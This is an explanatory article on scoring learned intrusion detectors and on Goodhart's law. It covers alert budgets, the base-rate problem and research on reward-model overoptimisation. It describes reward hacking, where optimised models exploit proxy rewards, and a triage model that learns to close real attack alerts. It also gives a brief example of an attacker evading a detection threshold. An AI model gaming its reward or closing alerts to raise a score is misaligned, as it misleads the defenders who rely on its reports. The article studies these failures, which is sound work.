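# Over-optimised intrusion detectors: when scores rise, coverage falls and attackers adapt

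## What a learned intrusion detector is and how it is scored

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or network and raises an alert when it finds signs of unauthorised use. Host-based systems read one machine's own records, such as logins, running programs and system calls, while network-based systems read the traffic between machines. Engineers originally wrote the detection rules by hand, and many still do. A learned intrusion detector instead derives its rule from past network traffic, host logs or alerts, and uses it to flag or rank signs of attack. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, reports that most current research on intrusion detection uses machine learning, but that only a fraction of working security teams used it at the start of the 2020s.

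Researchers compare these detectors by their scores, and buyers often choose between them the same way. A score is useful to the extent that it tracks how many of the attacks that a defender will face are reported to someone who can act on them.

### From a connection to an analyst

In November 2021 an attacker broke into a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing centre in Illinois, through a Postgres database where one username had no password. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs the attack from the centre's incident report and alert logs. The attacker got in at 03:42 and two minutes later downloaded three files, at least one of them malicious. The server then began to scan outside machines, try web logins and guess passwords. The break-in raised no alert. The first alert came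 at 03:44, because the server had contacted 250 different hosts on one port within five seconds. By 07:11 there were 1,101 alerts, and an analyst recognised the incident and cut the server off.

The events in this case were network connections. Network equipment commonly summarises these as flow records, which contain the two addresses, the two ports and the protocol, along with statistics such as duration and byte counts. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) links the growing reliance on flow records to encryption, which hides the content of the traffic from the sensor. A detector computes features, which are numbers that describe the events, such as how many different hosts were contacted in the last five seconds.

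The detector then turns features into a score. Yang and colleagues computed a simple one after the fact. The centre's hosts averaged 0.14 alerts each in a four-hour window, with a standard deviation of 12.65. The compromised server had 1,100 alerts, about 87 standard deviations above the mean. The system raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. A threshold of three standard deviations would flag this server. Lowering the threshold catches fainter attacks but also flags more harmless anomalies.

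Analysts have limited attention, so alerts are filtered before reaching them, a step called triage. Rules, people or another model can do the filtering. On the day of the Postgres attack, the centre's network monitor raised 17,839 alerts, and about 16,700 of them were unrelated to the attack.

Few of the attacker's connections would have proved much alone. The same address had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier and set off five alerts, too weak a signal to draw attention. El Mahdaouy and colleagues object to the usual practice of scoring each flow as an independent sample because the evidence for a real campaign may be spread across many flows and hosts, and over minutes or days.

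### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

The rule about 250 hosts in five seconds is a signature in the broad sense, meaning that somebody decided in advance what bad behaviour looks like and wrote it down. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains that signatures catch known attacks promptly but have difficulty with unknown ones. It adds that making a signature more general lets it match more variants of an attack but also causes more false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), drawing on evidence from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alerts, reports that rules matching a generalised characteristic significantly increase analysts' workload. Rule writers believe that such rules raise coverage.

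A supervised classifier uses a rule fitted to data instead of one written by an engineer. Its developers give it correctly labelled examples of attacks and benign events, and training adjusts its parameters until its output separates the two classes. The classifier can combine dozens of features in ways no engineer would write out, but what it classifies as an attack depends on the attacks in its training data.

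An anomaly detector needs no attack examples. It models normal activity and scores how far new activity departs from it, as the four-hour alert count does on a small scale. A popular modern version is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. After training on benign traffic, it reconstructs similar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. This can in principle catch new attacks, but it flags anything unusual, whether or not it is an attack. It also needs a clean baseline of normal traffic. In *Expectations Versus Reality*, Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran existing detectors on datasets other than the detectors' own and found that several public datasets lack such a baseline. No detector scored best on every dataset. A supervised deep network had the best average score, but HELAD, a system that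 builds on autoencoders, beat it on one of the datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices.

### Where the labels come from

Supervised training and every test need labels. At NCSA, the labels came from incident reports that security staff had written on 227 successful attacks over twenty years. Two of the researchers needed one to two months to annotate the reports. Only eleven of the attacks fell within the roughly four years that the alert data cover. For the more recent attacks with usable dates, the investigation after discovery took 53 days on average.

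Of 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, Yang and colleagues could tie 1,114, about 0.01%, to successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts. About 49% were benign triggers, meaning alerts that fire correctly on activity with a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own vulnerability scans. Nobody could confidently explain the remaining 24%. Labels that allow only "malicious" or "benign" suit this mix poorly. If developers mark failed attempts as malicious, the model may learn to produce yet more alerts that need no response. If they mark them as benign, it learns that scanning and password guessing are normal. Labels taken from alerts would also miss some attacks. Four of the eleven attacks set off no relevant network alert, and users or other tools discovered them instead.

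Goldschmidt and Chudá add that experts often struggle to label network data, that detectors give conflicting results on the same traffic, and that even an infected machine sends plenty of legitimate traffic. Real captures also contain addresses and message contents that organisations cannot share. Most public datasets therefore hold emulated traffic from a laboratory testbed, where the researchers launch the attacks themselves and so know the labels. Some of these datasets have flaws that inflate scores.

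### The confusion matrix and the usual scores

Once a test has labels, every event falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. Take a network that produces 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of them from attacks, and a detector that flags 99% of attack events and 0.1% of benign ones. On an average day the cells fill up like this:

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not |
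|---|---|---|
| Attack event | true positive (TP): 19.8 | false negative (FN): 0.2 |
| Benign event | false positive (FP): about 1,000 | true negative (TN): about 998,980 |

The common scores are ratios of these cells. The last column gives the same detector's results on a balanced test of 1,000 attack and 1,000 benign events.

| Score | Formula | The day above | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
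| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.019 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.038 | 0.994 |

Recall is the share of attacks in the test that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign events it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are for real attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. The detector is the same in both columns, but its F1 falls from nearly perfect to nearly zero because the mix of events changed.

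All four scores depend on a threshold, but two others, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC, summarise performance across all thresholds. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it, ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack event scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Random scores give a ROC-AUC of 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under it, PR-AUC, is in practice calculated by multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold and adding the results. Random scores give a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of attacks in the data, which is 0.00002 here.

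The two areas can differ greatly. If all 20 attack events score above 99.9% of the benign events and below the other 0.1%, ROC-AUC is 0.999. But PR-AUC is about 0.01, because about 1,000 benign events score above every attack.

### The base-rate problem

A precision of 2% from a detector with 99% recall surprises most people. Axelsson traced the surprise to the base-rate fallacy, the habit of ignoring how rare a condition is when judging a test for it. Write π for the share of events that are attacks, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives

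precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With π at 0.00002, the term with F is much larger than the other unless F is also tiny. In Axelsson's own figures, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, raising recall from 0.7 to 1.0 lifts precision only from about 58% to 66%. For half the alerts in the worked example to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.002%, or 20 false alarms a day. Axelsson therefore concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's performance more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

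Axelsson's scenario was a small installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. He grouped the records by tens into 100,000 events. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then means 100 false alarms a day, compared with 1,000 if each record is counted separately, though precision is about 2% either way. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as an event.

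Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day. At NCSA, failed attempts were far more frequent than that, and successful break-ins were far rarer. The base rate therefore depends on whether a defender wants alerts for failed attempts or successful break-ins.

### Recall within an alert budget

Whether 1,000 false alarms a day is too many depends on who has to read them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) put 52 volunteers, recruited through a university's computing mailing lists, security office and courses, in the role of junior analysts. One group received alarms of which 50% were false, the other 86%. The second group took about 40% longer, and its escalations had a median precision of 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the first group. Much of the gap in precision again comes from the base rate, since someone who escalated true and false alarms at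 the same rates as the first group would have a precision of roughly 0.4 on the second group's alarms. The share of true alarms that participants caught did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment is therefore better evidence for limiting false alarms to save analysts' time than for the common belief that false alarms make analysts miss attacks, though they might still have that effect when attacks are rarer than in this experiment.

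Time to check alerts is scarce. The alarms in the second group were simple, and each took 21 seconds to check. At NCSA, about 13,800 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking. Even at 21 seconds each, checking them all would take around 80 hours of work a day, and the team had nine people.

This is an argument for fixing an alert budget, the number of false alarms analysts can examine each day, and measuring the share of attacks a detector finds within it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) calls this measure R@B, the highest recall at any threshold that yields at most B false positives a day. The detector in the earlier example, with a ROC-AUC of 0.999, has an R@10 and an R@100 of zero.

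Canale tested detection pipelines in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. In one set of runs, the pipelines reduced 422,509 events a day to 4,732 signals and then to 85 alerts. The budget reversed the ranking of methods. Signatures found 73% of the attacks without it, more than most rivals, but produced 4,640 false positives a day, and within a budget of 100 they found 1%. A method that combines signals about the same person or machine, and gives less weight to signals that fire often, found 62% without the budget and 49% within a budget of ten.

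R@B also has a weakness, because it uses the test labels to choose the threshold. When Canale fixed thresholds beforehand on separate simulated worlds, the best pipelines had almost the same recall, but two to four of the seven test worlds exceeded ten false positives a day.

Others define the budget as a share of the queue. *CT0* (2026), an evaluation of a transformer model for cybersecurity, allowed review of 25% of the alert groups each hour in a public collection of 1.59 million alerts. The model's ranking kept 6.0% of the groups that belonged to attacks, while ranking by alert count alone kept 42.4%. This simple comparison shows how poor the model's score was. The model received only rule names and coarse counts, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform with richer inputs.

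### Learning triage from a reward

Some systems learn triage by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and feedback instead of copying correct answers. The program receives a state, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, and training adjusts it to raise the expected total reward. In one of Canale's experiments, the state is an alert with the events behind it and some context about the people and machines involved. The action is a verdict: close the alert, send it to review or call it malicious. The model earns one point for a correct verdict and half a point for sending an attack to review. It loses one point for closing a real attack and half a point for calling a false alarm malicious. It also earns reward for citing the right evidence. Training raises the total reward whether or not the point values reflect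 the harm a missed attack would do.

*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) treats triage as a decision problem under limited analyst capacity and compares a reinforcement-learning policy with two anomaly detectors. The policy had the lowest benign-escalation fraction, 0.000 against 0.007 and 0.041 for the detectors. This is a good result on wasted effort, but it doesn't measure how many attacks triage missed, and a policy that escalates very little can also achieve it. The three methods also ranked largely different groups of alerts at the top, which a single number would not reveal.

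### Proxy scores and coverage

A defender wants coverage, which is the share of the attacks they face, including new types, that the detector flags within the alert budget. Nobody can compute it in advance because some of those attacks do not exist yet. Developers therefore optimise a proxy score, such as a reward, an F1 score on a benchmark or a result in a product test. Even R@B is a proxy, because it counts only the attacks in one test. Canale's tuned pipeline, which follows links between people, machines and services, had a recall of 0.97 on the attack types that existed when the rules were tuned and 0.30 on ten types added afterwards.

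All machine learning relies on proxies. These work well in many fields, but Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why intrusion detection is harder. Errors do far more harm than a bad product recommendation, because a missed attack can lead to a break-in and each false alarm takes an analyst's time. Traffic varies enormously between networks and from hour to hour, so a test on one network is weak evidence about another. There is also a semantic gap, because a detector typically measures whether activity is unusual, while an operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Sound evaluation is difficult too, partly because good public data is scarce. Sommer and Paxson used these problems to explain why operators had been slow to adopt anomaly detectors that did well in research. Goldschmidt and Chudá judge that most of the problems persist.

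The two ways a proxy score can diverge from coverage are score inflation, where the score overstates coverage that has not changed, and coverage loss, where the score holds steady or rises while coverage falls. A defender who sees only the score cannot tell either from real progress. When does a better score fail to mean better coverage? Does the score still reflect coverage once an attacker responds to the detector?

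## Why optimising a proxy score can inflate it and lower the true one

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Applied to intrusion detection, Goodhart's law means that F1 may track coverage badly across detectors that people built to have a high F1, even if it tracks coverage well across other detectors.

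Several mechanisms can cause the result that Goodhart's law describes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four. The differences matter to a defender because some mechanisms only inflate the score, while others can reduce coverage.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A measurement is the true quantity plus some error, so picking the highest measurement selects for both quality and luck. A team that tests 50 detectors on one small set of attacks and buys the top scorer will probably get a good detector, but one whose true performance is below its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because every proxy is inexact.

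Extremal Goodhart comes from pushing a proxy beyond the range in which anyone checked it. Precision, for example, rises together with coverage while a detector raises more alerts than analysts can read, because a higher threshold removes mostly false alarms and lets analysts reach more of the real attacks. Once analysts can read every alert, raising the threshold further discards real attacks along with false alarms, so coverage falls while precision keeps rising towards 100%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, treats this variant as especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

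Causal Goodhart happens when an action changes the score without changing the goal. Suppose detectors that recognise many known attack tools also tend to catch new attacks, because good logging helps with both. A developer who adds signatures for the exact file names in the test raises the score without improving the logging. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning.

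Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. An attacker who learns of NCSA's rule about 250 hosts in five seconds can contact 249 in that time. The rule misses this attacker, though its recall on old attacks stays the same. Incentives can create the same problem without an attacker. Manheim and Garrabrant recall a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred them in response. A vendor whose sales depend on a product test has a similar reason to raise the result in the cheapest way.

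Regressional Goodhart normally only inflates the score. Causal Goodhart usually does the same, because the extra signatures leave the rest of the detector unchanged. Those signatures can still lower coverage if they fire often enough to use up the alert budget, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that an extreme intervention can work less well than a moderate one. Extremal and adversarial Goodhart can lower coverage directly. The variants often occur together, so a fall in coverage alone does not show which one caused it.

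### The best of 100 detectors

To illustrate the regressional case, suppose a team builds 100 candidate detectors. Their true quality G follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds independent, normally distributed noise Z with the same standard deviation. The measured score is M = G + Z, and because variances add, its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41 points. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 3.5 points above average.

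To find how much of that is real, measure everything from the average and use the standard result for normal variables:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

With equal variances the fraction is one half. The winner is truly about 1.8 points above average, and the other 1.8 points are luck. A larger search changes the numbers as follows:

| Candidates tested | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality if the test had no noise |
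|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Testing more candidates improves the choice every time, but it also widens the gap between the chosen candidate's score and its true performance. This inflates the score without reducing coverage. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects this inflation to the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than its estimate. The same selection happens when a researcher runs one anomaly detector many times and reports the best run.

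The noise in a detector test can easily be this large. If a detector truly catches 80% of attacks, its measured recall on 100 independent attacks has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Using 400 attacks would halve that. In the example, halving the noise would lower the winner's score to 2.8 points and raise its true quality to 2.2. Candidates tested on the same attacks also share some of their luck. Shared luck does not help one candidate beat another, so the inflation is often smaller than a calculation that assumes independent noise would suggest.

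### When the errors have heavy tails

The calculation assumed normally distributed noise, in which huge errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 100 has a bug that leaks the labels into its features. A leaking candidate scores 99% whatever its real quality, while the sound candidates score between 70% and 90%. A team that tests 10 candidates has a 10% chance of picking a leaking one. With 100 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. The winner is then only an average detector, so testing more candidates at first improves the true quality of the winner and later lowers it back to average.

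El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out the general theory in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy, and ask how the measure and goal correlate among the top scorers as selection becomes stricter. The correlation depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws, whose density falls as x to the power −β, are the standard example.

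| True quality | Error | What happens among the very top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation fades slowly towards zero; true quality keeps rising |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero; true quality levels off |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative; true quality rises, then falls back to the overall average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Correlation approaches 1 |
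| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Correlation turns negative, but later |

The negative correlation seems odd at first, because the error has nothing to do with quality. It comes from a property of power laws: the further out an error already is, the further beyond that point it can be expected to lie. Take β = 3.5 and a cut-off score of 2, with true quality between 0 and 1. A worthless candidate needs an error of at least 2 to pass. Given that it passes, its expected error is 2 + 2/1.5, or 3.33, which is also its expected score. A perfect candidate needs an error of only 1, and its expected score is 1 + 1 + 1/1.5, or 2.67. Among the candidates that pass, the worthless ones have the higher scores. In general, the expected score of a candidate with quality g that passes a cut-off m is

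m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

which falls as g rises.

Even when a measure correlates highly with the goal overall, selecting only the top scorers can be unsafe. For small errors with heavy tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all candidates. That share is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Normal noise is far less harmful. In the example of the 100 detectors, picking the single best scorer still helped, although the correlation was only 0.71. A heavy-tailed goal also lets selection go further before it causes harm. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, both tails were power laws and the error's was thicker, yet the correlation among those selected turned negative only when the selection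 reached about one candidate in four million. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, likewise concludes from these results that optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail and can become useless or harmful as the error's tail thickens.

When a proxy's errors are independent of true quality, a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of passing the cut-off, so the group that passes cannot be worse on average than a random group. It can still be worse than the group a milder cut-off would have chosen. If the errors depend on quality, this guarantee no longer holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have the thickest tails where the goal is lowest, and stricter selection then drives the expected goal towards minus infinity.

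Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined the dependence between goal and error more closely. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises under selection, and dependence changes only how fast. When the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, selection drives the goal to its minimum. In that example a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster, so tail thickness alone does not determine the outcome. A comparable detector would have learned the quirks of a testbed and little about attacks, giving it both the largest undeserved score and the least real skill.

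None of these papers measured the errors in detector scores. Recall and F1 cannot exceed 1, so strictly speaking their errors cannot have heavy tails. But the leaking candidates above show that a rare error of moderate size can still mislead selection if it lifts a detector's score above those of all the sound ones.

### Gold and proxy reward models

So far the optimiser has only chosen among finished candidates. Training continually adjusts the model to raise its proxy score, and the first careful measurements of the effects were made on language models. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Checking people's actual preferences at every stage would need a great many human labels.

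In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labelling by using a model instead. They treated the scores from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

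They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. To put the amount of optimisation on a scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's distribution of outputs, π, has moved from the original model's, π₀:

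KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. KL is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as π favours outputs that were rare under π₀. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, KL equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for the best of 100 and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

The proxy score rose throughout. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured as the gain over the original model:

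- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how soon it starts to fall. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. In the reinforcement-learning formula, it is back at its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Both formulas are empirical, and the reinforcement-learning one cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But the researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

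The gain from picking the best of many draws should grow roughly as √KL, because the highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n) and the KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly as ln n.

With larger proxy models, the gold score peaked higher and declined later. More training data also helped, although the researchers found no simple rule for how much, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less than they expected. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

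Normal, independent noise cannot make the gold score fall, as the example of the 100 detectors showed, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will give long answers high scores even when the extra length no longer helps, and optimisation will lead to those answers. This is an interpretation, because the experiment did not separate the mechanisms, but it is the usual one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also describes strong optimisation as pushing a model into outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

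A common safeguard subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, though they caution that this could depend on the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a stricter limit on what a KL penalty can prevent. If the reward's errors have heavy tails, a model can behave like the original nearly all the time but occasionally produce an output with an enormous error. Making such errors t times larger and t times rarer leaves the average reward gain about the same, while the KL divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero. A model can thus earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no penalty and no improvement in what the developers wanted. If the errors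 have light tails and are independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two public reward models and found that rewards looked approximately normal for most of the inputs they tried. A direct search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. Producing the search's best text 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. This is evidence against the catastrophic case for those models, but it does not establish the safe case, because the proof for light tails also requires independent errors, and the researchers think that real errors violate that condition.

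### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how far one can safely optimise against a proxy trained on a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an answer. With M comparisons in the training data and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

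They derive it from a simplified model. The true rewards of all possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A reference policy picks answers without regard to reward. An informed policy may use the M comparisons but must stay within K nats of the reference. Its gain then cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

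This bound combines two limits. First, a policy that moves at most K nats from the reference can gain at most σ√(2K), whatever data it has. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. At best, the policy picks the highest of the roughly 2pM relevant answers it has evidence about, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves a gain of the same order, even with noisy labels.

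In practice, the budget K should grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one lets the policy optimise for differences in proxy reward that the data don't support.

Their experiment repeats the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The training data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. For the test, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n and a method that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and recorded the highest gold score reached.

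For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, the √(ln M) curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. A plain ln M curve did almost as well in the first case, explaining 99.0%, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. The experiment establishes that returns to data diminish very quickly, but it supports the square-root form less firmly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but √(ln M) by only 1.4.

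The law describes only the peak, which the researchers located using the gold score, so a developer who sees only the proxy score would not know when to stop. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold rewards inspected for four prompts were all skewed towards low values. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work. Other measures, such as combining several reward models in an ensemble, can soften over-optimisation, but the law does not cover them.

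### Why reinforcement learning can turn the wrong way

In the results above, the proxy fails because it contains errors or because optimisation reaches unfamiliar cases. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that even a noise-free proxy can produce the same rise and fall if it weights goals slightly wrongly.

The analysis covers decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. Each policy has an occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so each reward defines a direction, and training moves the policy's occupancy measure as far as possible in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true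 reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree.

If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, training inside the solid raises both. When training reaches a face, it can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction can lower the true reward.

Suppose a triage policy spends a share x of the analysts' day on loud attacks and a share y on quiet ones, with x + y at most 1. The true value is x + 2y, because quiet attacks do more damage, but the training reward is 2x + y. The angle between their gradients is 37 degrees. Starting from an idle day, steepest ascent on the training reward adds two units of x for each unit of y until the day is full, at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3. By then the true value has risen from 0 to 1.33. The reward can now increase only if the policy moves time from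 quiet attacks to loud ones, so training ends with x = 1 and y = 0. This last stage raises the training reward from 1.67 to 2 and lowers the true value from 1.33 to 1.

The wrong weights did no visible harm until the alert budget ran out. This kind of reversal can happen in any triage model trained on a fixed reward under an alert budget, depending on the reward and the mix of attacks.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this reversal happens in small grid worlds, random decision problems and tree-shaped ones, using proxies that blended the true reward with a second random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so a flawed proxy doesn't always lead to loss. Falls were more likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was large and when optimisation was strong.

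They also derived a stopping rule for someone who knows an upper limit θ on the angle. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the triage example that threshold is 1.34. The gain per unit of distance is 2.24 inside the triangle and 0.71 along its edge, so the rule stops training as soon as the day is full, which is the best point on this path. The rule prevented a fall in every one of their experiments, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to be safe for every true reward that the angle allows. If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

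### What carries over to detectors

These mechanisms apply to detectors because they depend only on general conditions. Choosing the best of many noisy test results inflates the winner's score, whatever the test measures. As the number of candidates grows, a rare large error becomes more likely to decide the winner. A fixed budget forces trade-offs in triage, just as a boundary does in a decision problem. Learned triage most closely resembles the experiments because it has a policy, a reward and limited capacity.

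The measurements come from language models and small artificial decision problems, so there is no reason to expect a detector's coverage to peak at the same number of nats or to fall in a fifth of training runs. A classifier trained on labelled traffic may not even have an original policy from which to measure KL divergence. The count of comparisons has no obvious counterpart either. One attack can generate thousands of flow records that carry nearly the same information, so a dataset with a million labelled flows may contain evidence about only a handful of attacks. Scarce evidence plausibly supports little optimisation for detectors too, but a developer cannot use the formula to calculate how much.

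The researchers could see where the true score peaked because every experiment had a gold model or a known reward function to measure it. A defender has no such measure of coverage and sees only the proxy rising. Developers can partly fill this gap by testing the detector on attack types they kept out of training and tuning, but how well this works depends on how closely those attacks resemble future ones.

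Finally, none of this work includes an attacker. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that their laws might break down if stronger models did. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave malicious players to future work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang come closest, warning that tests on fixed datasets cannot measure how a deployed system changes its surroundings. They simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users grow attached to what it shows them, and chose its setting with a test that underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 settings, the correlation between test score and real outcome was 0.8. The setting with the best test score, 61,099, had a real value of 986, while the best available setting had a real value of 56,539. An attacker who studies a detector also changes its surroundings, with the aim of making it fail.

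## How a fixed reward decides which alerts a detector drops

The rising and falling true scores in the last section came from general-purpose language models and small artificial problems. In November 2026, Canale ran a test closer to intrusion detection, using a fixed reward to train a model that triages security alerts, with true labels to check it against. In most runs, the model learned to close more false alarms but also closed more alerts about real attacks.

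### The simulated company and its triage model

Canale's simulated company has 200 people with 343 managed devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Its 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day, from staff logins and management approvals to the system calls of running programs. The simulator plants every attack, so the labels are exact.

Canale wrote 26 attack types. In one, an account logs in from Zurich and 40 minutes later from São Paulo. In another, an engineer uses emergency ("break-glass") access when there is no emergency. Canale wrote 16 of the types before tuning the detection rules and the other ten afterwards, to measure performance on attacks that nobody had in mind during tuning. The simulator also produces harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as break-glass access during a genuine incident or a nightly backup that copies a lot of data.

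The triage model reads up to 25 of the events behind each alert, along with context such as the person's role and whether they are on call. It outputs a verdict, a confidence and a list of the events it relied on. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert. Any other answer leaves it for an analyst.

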